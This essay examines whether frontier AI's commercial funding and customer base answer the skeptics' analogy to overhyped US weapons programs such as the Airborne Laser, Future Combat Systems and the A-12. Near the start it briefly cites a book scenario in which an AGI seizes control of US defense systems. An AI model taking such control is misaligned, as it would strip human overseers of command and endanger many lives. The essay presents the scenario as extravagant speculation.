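# Does commercial success set frontier AI apart from overhyped defense programs?

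## The comparison with past defense hype and the reply from commercial origin

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some leaders of AI companies say it is close, and some writers on defense expect it to upend war. Many national security scholars are doubtful, partly because a good number of the technologies previously presented to the Pentagon as revolutionary disappointed. One reply is that those programs had a single government customer, whereas private investors fund frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them) and very large numbers of people use it.

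Some of the claims in dispute are extravagant. Ben Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, February 2026) includes a scenario in which an American AGI takes total control of US defense systems on 27 May 2030, a Chinese AGI responds within 12 hours, and the two destroy each other. Definitions of AGI also vary a good deal. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) says the term has no clear meaning, though most definitions involve outperforming people across nearly all tasks. Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) defines AGI more strictly, as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in every area, and puts the chance of such a system by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero.

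### The argument from past defense programs

Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, gives one of the clearest recent versions of the historical argument in *The Case for Caution* (2025). He describes a "graveyard" of American defense revolutions, and his main example is the Pentomic Army of the 1950s. The Army then believed that tactical nuclear weapons would define the next war, so it scrapped its regimental system and reorganized its divisions into five "battle groups" each, meant to disperse and survive an atomic attack. It also changed its command relationships and built new logistics to match.

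The weapons proved politically unusable and awkward to fight with. The Army ended up with battle groups too small for sustained combat and command posts too fragmented to direct units on the move. Another article in War on the Rocks, which also published Plummer's essay, dates the Pentomic division to 1956–1962. Plummer says the whole transformation lasted nearly a decade, during which the Army was less ready for its actual missions. He finds the same flaw in later efforts, including Future Combat Systems, the Army's abandoned plan for automated and unmanned formations.

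The Pentomic case is a slightly odd fit for an argument about AGI. The bombs worked, but the Army was wrong about what it could do with them, and skepticism toward the physicists would not have corrected that mistake. The case suits Plummer's purpose, since he advises the Pentagon not to reorganize itself around AI yet and never mentions AGI. It is less suited to a skeptic who doubts that AGI will arrive at all.

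Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of security and technology, comes closer to explaining why the promises themselves go wrong. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, goes through missile defense, rail guns, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons such as the Airborne Laser, and finds officials and contractors calling each of them revolutionary or something close to it. He traces the optimism to three sources:

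- habits of mind, such as the planning fallacy (underestimating time, cost and risk because one ignores how similar projects went);
- a military "can-do" culture that treats doubts as defeatism;
- competition for money, which encourages strategic misrepresentation, meaning deliberately optimistic forecasts that people make to win or keep funding.

In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), Lin says that a program that promises to do a little better will struggle to find funding, so everything has to be transformational.

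Officials spoke of unprecedented change and complexity before the current generation of weapons existed. Schousboe (2019), in *The Pitfalls of Writing About Revolutionary Defense Technology*, collected official statements from 1987 to 2018 and found this language throughout. If officials describe every period this way, their description is little evidence that any one period is unusual.

Another precedent comes from AI itself. In *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) recall the ten-year, $1 billion machine intelligence program that the Pentagon's research arm began in 1983. Computer scientists called it unrealistic from the start, the Pentagon came to regard it as a failure, and funders then avoided the field for years. But Ciocca and her coauthors considered AI transformative, and they worried that another round of disappointment would make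 the United States give up on it.

None of these writers sets out the whole argument against AGI claims, but one can assemble it from their parts. Call it the hype analogy:

1. For decades, US defense officials and contractors described one technology after another as revolutionary, and many of these technologies did not deliver what their backers had promised.
2. The failures had common causes. The backers gained from optimism, shared habits of mind that favored it, and met too little resistance before the money was gone.
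3. People who say that AGI is near make similar promises and have similar reasons for optimism.
4. So, unless someone can point to a relevant difference, their claims deserve a similar discount.

Much of the third premise comes from Lindsay, who writes that AI firms gain from talk of AGI, and that defense contractors and acquisition offices gain from talk of China or Russia winning the race to build it.

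The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a list of failed programs leaves out the ones that succeeded. Neither Plummer nor Lin counts how many supposed revolutions succeeded, and some did. Lin credits precision weapons and stealth with much of the quick victory over Iraq in 1991. He also cites GPS, which government auditors criticized in 1977 and which now guides nearly every US military platform. His conclusion is Amara's Law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. On that reading, the record mostly counts against promises about timing. The analogy therefore still applies to the claim that AGI is near, but it gives little support to the view that AI will come to nothing.

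### Reference classes and relevant differences

The hype analogy is an argument from a reference class. The forecaster asks how similar cases turned out instead of studying the details of the case at hand. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the "outside view", and there is decent evidence that it helps. Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, describes an experiment in which new college students predicted, on average, that they would do better than 84 percent of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and its average prediction was 20 percent lower, though still too high.

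In its formal version the method has a simple effect. As *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains, the forecaster moves the initial best guess toward the average for the class and widens the range of outcomes to match. For a probability, one can write the first of these steps as

p = wb + (1 − w)e

where e is the estimate from the details of the case, b is the success rate in the class, and w is the weight that the class deserves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company's staff put the chance of AGI within five years at 60 percent, and that 10 percent of past defense revolutions arrived on schedule. With equal weights the answer is 35 percent. With a weight of 0.2 on the class it is 50 percent. Nobody has a good figure for b, for the reason just given, so the formula cannot settle anything here. It does show where the disagreement lies. People who invoke AI's commercial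 origin are mostly arguing that w should be small.

Anyone who argues that frontier AI is different has to be careful, because nearly everyone with a project thinks it is special. Flyvbjerg calls this uniqueness bias. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), he points out that people who believe their project is unique will conclude that no similar projects exist, and so will never look at the record. A planner would say "this time is different" whether they were biased or right. Flyvbjerg also makes two concessions that matter for AGI. He grants that the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar projects, can miss outcomes with no precedent, and that the right reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies.

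It is hard to choose a reference class for frontier AI. It could be grouped with American wonder weapons, earlier AI programs, investment booms, or broad technologies like electricity and the internet, and each grouping gives a different success rate. The statistics don't show which grouping is right, so choosing one requires a view about what caused the outcomes.

Philosophers who study analogy have reached much the same position. An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two cases and infers a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) rejects judging such arguments by counting similarities and differences, since many of both are irrelevant. It favors Paul Bartha's approach, in which one first states the connection that produced the result in the original case, then asks whether the new case is known to lack something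 that connection needs. If it is, there is a critical disanalogy and the argument fails.

A line of British court cases from the same entry shows how this works. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. Part of the reasoning was that the consumer had no chance to inspect the product first. A court later extended the principle to a firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse, even though lifts and ginger beer have almost nothing in common. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane. He had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects, so part of the reason for the rule did not apply to him.

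A difference between frontier AI and earlier defense programs counts against the hype analogy only if it removes or weakens something that made the earlier promises fail. Private ownership is therefore not enough by itself, and neither is the fact that AI is software. Lin discusses one difference unrelated to markets. A rail gun is a physical device with physical limits, while AI mainly coordinates other things, and developers can change software faster and more cheaply than hardware. This difference is relevant to some of the failures, since barrel wear and power supply contributed to the rail gun's failure. But it doesn't prevent wishful thinking, and Lin adds that economic, cognitive and organizational limits still constrain large software systems.

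### Three claims in the reply

The commercial-origin reply proposes a different set of relevant differences. It is really three claims, which can stand or fall separately.

One argument is that private investors fund frontier AI. A single-customer program develops a technology with one possible buyer (a monopsonist), usually a defense ministry. Defense ministries have often used cost-plus contracts, which repay the supplier's costs and add a fee, so the buyer bears most of the risk of failure. Investors in an AI company risk their own money, which should make them harder to fool. Flyvbjerg recommends a similar arrangement for public projects, because investors who bear the risk of a wrong forecast will examine it before they commit. Lin reports that newer defense startups already make this argument for themselves, but he describes it as a claim about their business model without an established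 track record behind it.

Another claim is that commercial customers judge whether a product works. In a program with a single customer, that judgment can take years, and the officials who make it may have staked their careers on the outcome. An AI company has many buyers who have no such stake and can stop paying when the product disappoints them, so it should lose sales fairly quickly if it exaggerates.

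The last is that outsiders can test a public AI model. When a weapon is secret, most people who can check claims about it work for the program or its sponsor. Anyone can put questions to a public AI model, including academics and competitors with a motive to find faults. Lin wants defense programs to commission independent reviews and red teams (groups whose job is to attack a plan or system) because these expose hidden assumptions. If the claim about outside testing is right, a public release brings some of that scrutiny without anyone commissioning it.

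These three claims call for different evidence. Investment reflects what investors expect, while use and revenue show that people now find a product worth their time or money. Only the claim about testing directly addresses capability. A company could have a lot of money and many satisfied customers without being anywhere near AGI.

People also draw conclusions of different strength from the reply. The strong conclusion is that the history of defense programs has no bearing on claims about AGI, so w in the formula is zero. The weak conclusion is that the analogy is less relevant, so w is above zero but lower than it would be for a new missile.

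The strong version looks hard to defend even before one examines the markets. It requires every important cause of the earlier failures to depend on having a single government buyer, and at least one cause on Lin's list, the planning fallacy, does not. Kahneman's standard example is students underestimating how long their theses will take, which involves no government buyer. The weak version requires only that investors, customers or outside testers catch some exaggerations that a program office would have let through.

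Even if the reply succeeded completely, it would remove only one of the skeptics' reasons for doubt. Lindsay's main objection to AGI is philosophical. He thinks predictions of AGI misunderstand what intelligence is, and that AI systems cannot make the moral and institutional commitments on which human judgment depends. That objection may well be wrong, but commercial success has little bearing on it.

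### Useful, transformative, or general

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three conclusions: that AI is useful, that it will transform war, and that AGI is near.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that AI is useful. Plummer expects it to speed up intelligence analysis, logistics and administration, and Lindsay agrees that it has an important role in national security organizations. Lin would judge military AI case by case. He lists several military systems that work, including one that predicts failures in thousands of components across more than 3,000 aircraft. He also describes a test of an experimental target-recognition algorithm. When the viewing angle changed, the algorithm was correct about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers.

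Writing in December 2025, Plummer accepts that AI could revolutionize war but denies that it has done so yet, and he does not think commercial uptake settles the matter. Since then, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), US Central Command has used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Palantir's Maven software to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. That is hard to reconcile with a view of military AI as back-office help. But the number of targets does not show how good they were or whether the speed changed the outcome, and Plummer could reasonably ask about both before supporting a redesign of the army.

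The claim that AGI is near is also separate, and it neither implies nor requires a transformation of war. An essay in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a country with AGI would probably gain military advantages, but that these are uncertain and easy to overstate, because enemies adapt and even very good plans run into trouble on the battlefield. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, considers it a strategic error to wait for a "messianic" AGI when the uneven breakthroughs already available could change military practice on their own.

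## Why weapons programs with one buyer overpromised

The argument that commercial success sets frontier AI apart depends on why earlier weapons programs failed. If they promised too much because the government was their only buyer, a technology with millions of customers may deserve less suspicion. The buyer matters much less if the programs failed because the engineering was too hard. The failures of the Airborne Laser, Future Combat Systems and the A-12 attack aircraft help separate these explanations. In all three, dependence on one buyer helped a bad estimate get approved and last for years, but it had less to do with why the hardware fell short.

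### How an inflated estimate gets through

A new weapon may be in development for ten years before anybody uses it. During that time, the company has to satisfy the officials who approve each year's funding. It can show them only test results, simulations and forecasts, so an attractive forecast helps it get approval. Many of those officials will have moved to other jobs before a soldier or pilot tries the finished weapon.

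Competition between suppliers doesn't prevent overpromising and can make it worse. Suppose five companies estimate a cost honestly, some guessing high and some low, and the Pentagon picks the cheapest. The winner will usually be a company that guessed too low, which economists call the winner's curse. In most auctions the winner pays for that mistake, so experienced bidders add a margin. A weapons supplier has less reason to, because after several years of design work the Pentagon can't replace it without starting over, so the two sides will probably renegotiate. Some companies bid low on purpose with this in mind, a practice called "buying in". The economist William Rogerson gave another reason in *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (1994). Suppliers make their real profit on the production contract, which they get only if the program survives development, so they will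 accept poor terms on the development work to reach it.

The officials who run a program have their own reasons for optimism, because they compete with other programs for the same budget. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Missile Defense* (2002) that the Pentagon's usual procedure made this worse. Officials had to set a weapon's requirements before they could get the program approved, and they had to get it approved before engineers analyzed whether the requirements were achievable. Competition for funds also encouraged officials to set requirements that made their weapon stand out.

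Once a program exists, its manager's main concern is to keep it alive. Lin points out that a program can't prove its worth if someone ends it early, so the manager has little reason to be fully candid about problems. That can lead to strategic misrepresentation. But Lin also allows that managers may sincerely believe their own story and explain away each bad result as an anomaly. Outsiders can't tell misrepresentation from sincere error, and the effect on the budget may be the same. The distinction matters for remedies because penalties for lying will not correct a sincere mistake. An independent estimate can expose either kind of error.

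Secrecy then limits who sees the bad results. Some weapons go into special-access programs, where each official needs specific permission to see the work, in addition to a security clearance. This protects the technology from foreign spies, but it also keeps out many of the cost analysts, engineers and congressional staff who might notice problems.

Finally, there is no other customer whose departure would warn everyone else. The Pentagon can cancel a weapon, but that is a single large decision, and it may threaten jobs in the districts of members of Congress.

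### Who pays for the overrun

Contracts affect how much a supplier loses by being wrong. A simple version of the arithmetic is

profit = F + s(T − C)

where F is the agreed fee, T the target cost, C the actual cost, and s the share of any overrun that the supplier bears. Under a pure cost-plus contract s is zero, and under a pure fixed-price contract it is one. Take a project with a target of $1 billion and a fee of $80 million that ends up costing $1.5 billion. On cost-plus terms the supplier still earns its $80 million. On fixed-price terms it loses $420 million. If it bears 30 percent of the overrun, it loses $70 million.

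When s is zero, a low estimate helps the supplier win the work and doesn't hurt it later, except perhaps by damaging its reputation. The newer defense startups that Lin describes go further, arguing that cost-plus contracts reward complexity and delay because a longer job brings more paid work.

Cost-plus contracts are still defensible, because nobody knows what the first weapon of its kind will cost. A company that had to absorb every overrun might refuse the job, demand an enormous margin or go bankrupt halfway through. The government can carry that risk more easily than any supplier. Cost-plus contracts therefore make some difficult projects possible, but they also give suppliers less reason to forecast accurately. Moving the risk back to the supplier doesn't always make the forecast more accurate, as the Navy discovered with the A-12.

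### The Airborne Laser

The Air Force started the Airborne Laser program in 1996 to put a powerful chemical laser on a Boeing 747 and destroy ballistic missiles just after launch, from several hundred kilometers away. Secretary of the Air Force Sheila Widnall said the laser might belong in the same league as the atomic bomb, the satellite, the jet engine, stealth and the microchip. The Air Force awarded a $1.1 billion contract for a prototype that would try to shoot down a missile within five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Next for Airborne Laser?*, but the first successful shootdown took almost fourteen years.

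The Air Force originally expected the Airborne Laser to cost $2.5 billion to develop and the first aircraft to enter service in 2006. By August 2001, GAO reported, the cost estimate had risen to $3.7 billion and the date had slipped to 2010. GAO's *Uncertainties Remain Concerning the Airborne Laser's Cost and Military Utility* (2004) found that the main contract had also roughly doubled, from about $1 billion to $2 billion by 2003. Later accounts use different baselines. The Arms Control Association cites GAO figures of $724 million in 1996 and $3.6 billion in 2009, while Satellite Today's *GAO Says Airborne Laser Costs Up Markedly* (2008) reports an increase from $1 billion to $5 billion. In the Satellite Today article, the head of the Missile Defense Agency, which had taken over the program in 2001, replied that the growth came early and that spending had since stayed within its limits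 for several years. The Pentagon ultimately invested more than $5 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

GAO traced the early estimates to the decision to start a formal acquisition program. The Air Force had planned to let its scientists work out the laser and its aiming system first, but they didn't have the money. Air Force officials knew that a program office could command a much larger budget, so they created one and made its manager responsible for the basic technology as well as the product. Pentagon rules then required the program to state its cost and schedule, when the laser had produced only a weak beam in a laboratory and the aiming system existed mostly as analytical studies.

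Competition for budgets led these programs to overpromise, even if nobody lied. Officials needed a program to get research money, and the program required numbers that nobody could yet calculate.

The optimism continued once testing began. The Pentagon rates the maturity of new technology from one to nine. Level four means engineers have shown that an idea is feasible, and level six means they have tested a prototype in a realistic laboratory or a simulated operating environment. The program office rated its laser a six, but GAO rated it a four because the tests had used one laser module with substitute parts, while the planned weapon needed 14 modules working together. Program officials said they lacked the time and money for a more realistic test. GAO reported that, two years later, forecasts of the laser's military usefulness still came from models and simulations, without any flight-test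 data.

The aircraft eventually worked in some tests. On 11 February 2010 it destroyed a short-range missile in flight off the coast of California, which the Missile Defense Agency's *Airborne Laser Test Bed Successful in Lethal Intercept Experiment* (2010) called a proof of concept. The aircraft hit both a liquid-fueled and a solid-fueled missile that month, although operators stopped another attempt before the target broke up. Two more tests, in September and October, failed. In the October test the sensors could not track the missile accurately enough for the laser to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Test fails for airborne laser designed to shoot down missiles* (2010).

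By then Defense Secretary Robert Gates had already decided against deployment. In congressional testimony that DTN News (2009) reproduced, he said the laser would have to be 20 to 30 times more powerful to fire from any distance. With the existing one, the 747 would have to circle inside Iran to hit an Iranian missile. He added that he knew of nobody at the Pentagon who thought the system should ever enter service. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that at a hearing the next day, the Missile Defense Agency's director said his engineers had solved the largest fundamental problem but still had to prove it. The two statements are compatible, because the agency was talking about whether a laser could destroy a missile and Gates about whether anyone could use it in a war. The Pentagon mothballed the aircraft in December 2011.

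A different customer would have faced the same limits on range, because the atmosphere weakens and scatters a laser beam, and a more powerful laser would have had to fit on an aircraft. A buyer less attached to the program might have noticed the problem sooner and spent less, but could not have turned this design into a useful weapon.

Secrecy explains little in this case. In its 1999 report *Defense Acquisitions*, GAO publicly advised the Air Force to reconsider buying a second development aircraft before flight tests had shown that the concept worked. The program deferred that purchase in 2004, and Gates did not cancel the aircraft until 2009. The auditors could inspect the program and publish what they found, but they had no power to stop payment. In a consumer market, a customer who reads a bad review can decide not to buy.

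### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was far larger. In October 1999 the Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, said the Army would be able to put a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours, a division within 120 hours and five divisions within 30 days. The Army later designed a new brigade around this goal, with manned vehicles, drones, robots and sensors on a single wireless network. The vehicles had to weigh less than 20 tons so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them, while the Army's main tank weighed more than 60. Commanders would make up for the thin armor with information, because soldiers who saw the enemy first could shoot first.

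RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), commissioned by the Army, found that the two promises that most influenced the design, the C-130 requirement and near-perfect battlefield intelligence, had the weakest technical basis. The C-130 was a stand-in for a large transport helicopter that the Army hoped to develop. By the time the Army stopped funding the helicopter, the weight limit had shaped everything else. Officials had also raised expectations in Congress and among the public, and people from the program complained to RAND that a "propaganda campaign" had promised more than engineers could deliver. The publicity made it hard to relax any requirement. The Army dropped the 96-hour target only in 2005, too late to make much difference.

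The need for approval did the most harm in this program, because the Army won support with specific, public promises and then had to keep designing the system to meet them.

The cost estimates show the same pressure. In April 2003 the Pentagon's independent cost analysts estimated that development would cost $24.8 billion. A month later the official baseline was $18.1 billion. By 2006 the program's own estimate was $26.4 billion, and the independent range was $32 billion to $44 billion, all in 2003 dollars. The 2003 and 2006 figures aren't exactly comparable, because the Army added four systems to the program in between. The program office also estimated lower running costs than the Army's own cost analysts did. It calculated that one of the new brigades would cost 11 percent less each year to operate and support than an existing heavy brigade, and the Army used such savings to justify the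 high purchase price. The Army's cost analysts calculated that it would cost 21 percent more.

The supplier's incentives were weak too. The Army hired Boeing to manage the whole program as well as supply parts of it, and offered extra fees for good performance. But Army officials controlled so many decisions that Boeing could always trace a problem back to an Army decision. RAND concluded that this made it difficult to pay the company less than the full fee. The contract also committed some of the fees early, which left the Army with less to offer when the hardest work began.

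Many of the program's problems were public, but people inside it could still keep some bad news from spreading. The new brigade depended on radios from two separate programs. RAND reports that for several years the managers of those programs restricted their engineers from communicating with colleagues on Future Combat Systems because they worried that word of technical difficulties would get out. Program officials also thought review teams often lacked the expertise, independence or standing to change anything.

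The program had undergone little testing for its size. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) found that 42 of the 52 critical technologies were below readiness level six when development began in 2003, and none had reached level seven, which requires a near-final prototype in realistic conditions. Six years later, three of the 44 technologies then on the list had reached level seven. The Army had tested its network with 30 radios, although a brigade might need as many as 5,000 and performance falls as more radios join. Nobody had yet shown in the field that a brigade could see first and shoot first, and the first major test of the network was not due until 2012. DefenceTalk reported that an Army general answered GAO's criticism by saying that the technologies were "where they need to be" and that 35 of them had reached level six. He and the auditors mostly agreed about the state of the technology,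 but the Army accepted a lower readiness level than GAO did.

Gates canceled the program in 2009, when the Army projected a total cost of $159 billion. Accounts of the Army's actual spending range from about $14 billion in the RAND study to at least $19 billion in Lin's article. Termination payments may explain part of the gap, since the Lexington Institute's *Army's Canceled Future Combat System Wasn't A Total Waste Of Money* puts the figure at $19.9 billion after the Army paid Boeing's termination fees. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan-era missile shield, cost tens of billions of dollars and led to no deployed weapons.

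Plummer says the technology for Future Combat Systems "simply did not mature", and the central idea would probably have failed on engineering grounds under any buyer. A 20-ton vehicle can't carry the armor of a 60-ton tank, and RAND concluded from Iraq and Afghanistan that no achievable level of battlefield intelligence could replace physical protection. But those wars also changed what the Army needed. Its planners had designed the brigade mainly to fight other armies, and roadside bombs exposed the weakness of that choice. Some of the parts, such as small robots and sensors, continued in later programs. The Army could have obtained them for much less if it had bought the parts separately and been allowed to drop the ones that failed.

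### The A-12

The A-12 was to be a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in 1988. The Supreme Court later described it as a fixed-price contract worth $4.8 billion, which means that, on paper, the companies carried the risk of an overrun. The usual complaint about cost-plus contracts, that the government pays for overruns, therefore doesn't apply.

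The companies underestimated the job anyway. They had trouble making the large composite parts, and the aircraft grew too heavy. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney presented the A-12 program to Congress as sound. Within weeks the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the first flight date and could not finish within the contract's ceiling price. Cheney canceled the program in January 1991, before any aircraft had flown, after nobody could tell him how much it would cost to complete.

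Many later accounts blame the secrecy of the A-12, a special-access program, for hiding its trouble from officials who could have acted. They have a good case, because the restrictions limited how many people checked the figures. But a Navy inquiry led by Chester Paul Beach, which reported in November 1990, also found a reluctance to pass on bad news. People inside the program had seen signs of a large overrun, yet their superiors kept receiving optimistic reports. Secrecy made this easier because fewer outsiders could contradict those reports.

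Secrecy even made it harder to settle who was to blame. The contractors said the government had withheld knowledge about stealth that they needed to build the aircraft. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges could not decide that claim without exposing state secrets, and sent the case back for further proceedings.

Of the three programs, the A-12 most strongly supports the idea that outside scrutiny would have helped. Scrutiny could have exposed the program's problems before Cheney vouched for it, though it would not have made the aircraft lighter. Stealth itself was not the obstacle. The Air Force had developed the F-117, another stealth attack aircraft, in deep secrecy, and it flew successfully in the 1991 war against Iraq, days after Cheney canceled the A-12. A secret program can therefore succeed when the engineering is within reach, but when it isn't, secrecy lets the program continue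 longer before anyone in authority finds out.

The fixed price may also have encouraged optimism. A company that expects the government to rescue it can bid below its likely costs and ask for relief later. In the formula above, s is a number in a contract, but its real value depends on whether the buyer will let the supplier take the loss. That is hard to believe when the buyer has no other aircraft on the way and few companies can build one.

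### GPS and the limits of the explanation

GPS succeeded with one buyer, so having one buyer is not enough to ruin a program. The Pentagon paid for GPS, the military services had to fit it into their budgets, and in the 1970s many people doubted that it would work. Lin notes that GAO complained in 1977 partly because the system's future users had not formally established that they needed it. Progress was slow, and at the start of the 1991 war the portable receivers weighed eight kilograms and were difficult to use. The military now relies on GPS so heavily that it worries about losing it.

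GPS eventually found civilian customers, but the government had to design the system and launch the first satellites before civilians had much to buy. The market therefore can't explain how the program got through its early years. Precision weapons and stealth aircraft also succeeded without a comparable civilian market.

GPS relied less on unproven technology than the failed programs did. The Navy had already shown in the 1960s that satellite navigation worked. A partly finished system was also useful, because even a few satellites gave a position for some hours of the day, and engineers could improve the receivers separately. The Future Combat Systems brigade made sense only if its armor, sensors and network worked together, and the Airborne Laser was of little use until it could fire from a safe distance. Both programs needed several difficult advances at about the same time, which would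 have made them poor private investments as well.

The 1977 criticism also shows that dependence on one buyer can lead to the opposite mistake, because a budget office can easily underfund something that its future users don't yet know they want. Private investors might not have done better with GPS. Its basic signal is free to anyone with a receiver, so a company that launched the satellites would have had trouble charging for it.

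## The case that commercial origin sets frontier AI apart

AI companies have charged for their products far more easily than a private GPS operator could have. Investors and customers have paid for most frontier AI work so far, which some former US officials see as a break from how earlier strategic technologies developed.

In an October 2024 speech introducing the Biden administration's strategy for AI and national security, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that many of the technological leaps of the past 80 years came out of public research, funding and procurement. His examples ranged from nuclear physics and space exploration to personal computing and the internet. He said the Pentagon and other agencies had also paid for a large share of AI research in the 20th century, but private companies had driven much of the progress of the last decade. Three months later, just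 before he left office, he repeated the contrast in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* and said the government and the companies would need a "new model of relationship."

Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, made the same comparison in a March 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. He later developed it with Tantum Collins, a former National Security Council official, in *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025). They point out that nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate commercial use, whereas AI companies found enormous demand. Those companies' revenue rose quickly, and investors now fund projects on a scale that once required government money. Buchanan discloses in the essay that he advises Anthropic.

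Sullivan, Buchanan and Collins were making points about governance, and none of them offered commercial success as evidence that AGI is near. Sullivan told his audience that private leadership made the government's job harder. In the same 2024 speech, he said that some experts expected AI to keep accelerating and others thought it would soon level off, and that he had to prepare for both. Buchanan and Collins argue that the companies now need things only a government can provide, such as faster approval for power plants and protection from foreign spies, and that the companies should help the military adopt AI in return.

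### An answer to the hype analogy

The officials contrast frontier AI with nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet, which were all government successes. That contrast doesn't yet answer the analogy to overhyped defense programs, because it can't explain why the Airborne Laser failed or why a private technology should do better. The commercial-origin argument also needs a premise about how false promises survive. Buchanan and Collins come close to the full argument but don't supply that premise, so the version below is a reconstruction.

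An overhyped program can last for years when only the officials who approved it can end it. An AI company depends on many customers and investors, and any of them can take their money to a rival without waiting for the others to agree. If the company's models did little of what it promised, its sales and funding would fall. Both have instead grown for several years, so the models probably do much of what buyers pay for.

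Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes clear what this argument depends on. Let H be the claim that a technology does useful work, and E the evidence. Then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence, E, if the technology works divided by its probability if the technology doesn't. Suppose E is ten years of government funding. GPS and the Airborne Laser both received that, but only GPS became usable. The ratio is therefore not much above one, and an outsider learns little from the funding. Now suppose E is several years of fast-growing sales to customers who can stop paying. A useless product could achieve that only if very many customers kept making the same expensive mistake. The ratio should therefore be much higher, provided that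 customers, rivals and investors punish disappointment.

### Customers, rivals and investors

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's customers have contracts that let them cut their use or stop altogether with little or no notice. About 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, so a disappointed customer can reduce its bill without cancelling, by sending Claude less work.

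Few of Anthropic's customers have promised to stay. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a commercial research firm, reports that signed contracts at the end of September covered $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than the company had earned in the previous three months. Businesses often use OpenAI's models alongside Anthropic's and move work between them as new releases change which is better. Anthropic would like to make leaving harder, and Kahn reports that it offers lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. As more businesses accept, Anthropic's revenue will become a weaker measure of whether they are still satisfied.

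AI companies have to keep competing after a sale, which affects their prices, whereas competition for a weapon mostly ends when the Pentagon picks a supplier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential".

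A buyer can give two models the same task and pay for the better one, so a company that overstates its lead will probably lose business. Competition does less to correct a mistake that all the companies share. If they all say AGI is close, none loses customers to the others for saying so.

Investors have their own reason to object to a bad forecast. Unlike a supplier on a cost-plus contract, an AI company selling to the public has no agreed fee to fall back on, and its profit is simply

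profit = R − C

where R is what customers choose to pay and C is everything the company spends. Much of C is fixed years ahead. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, Nolan reports, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It will owe much of that money even if customers use less than it expects. Its shareholders would then take the loss, unless a supplier or the government stepped in.

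Shareholders therefore have good reason to examine Anthropic's forecasts. Since its shares began trading in November, doubters have also been able to bet on a fall in the price by selling the shares short. Nobody had a comparable way to bet against the Airborne Laser.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, came under pressure from all three groups in the autumn of 2026. Its annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources (cited in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Several early testers disliked its newest model, GPT-6.2, and Google was gaining market share. OpenAI was also struggling to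 complete a $20 billion funding round, despite having already lowered both the amount and its target valuation.

The new model can't explain the whole slowdown, because it came out only in November. But Anthropic had a similar slowdown a few months earlier, in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes it partly to three Anthropic models that people disliked and an impressive one from OpenAI. If these accounts are right, customers responded within months. By contrast, plans to deploy the Airborne Laser lasted ten years after GAO publicly questioned the program.

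### Users, revenue and shares at the end of 2026

OpenAI announced at the end of July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). ChatGPT took three years and eight months to reach that number, though OpenAI had hoped to get there by the end of 2025 (문, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, 2026).

By early December, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million of them, roughly one in 12, were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. The free users are weaker evidence of value because they spend only their time, while OpenAI covers the expense.

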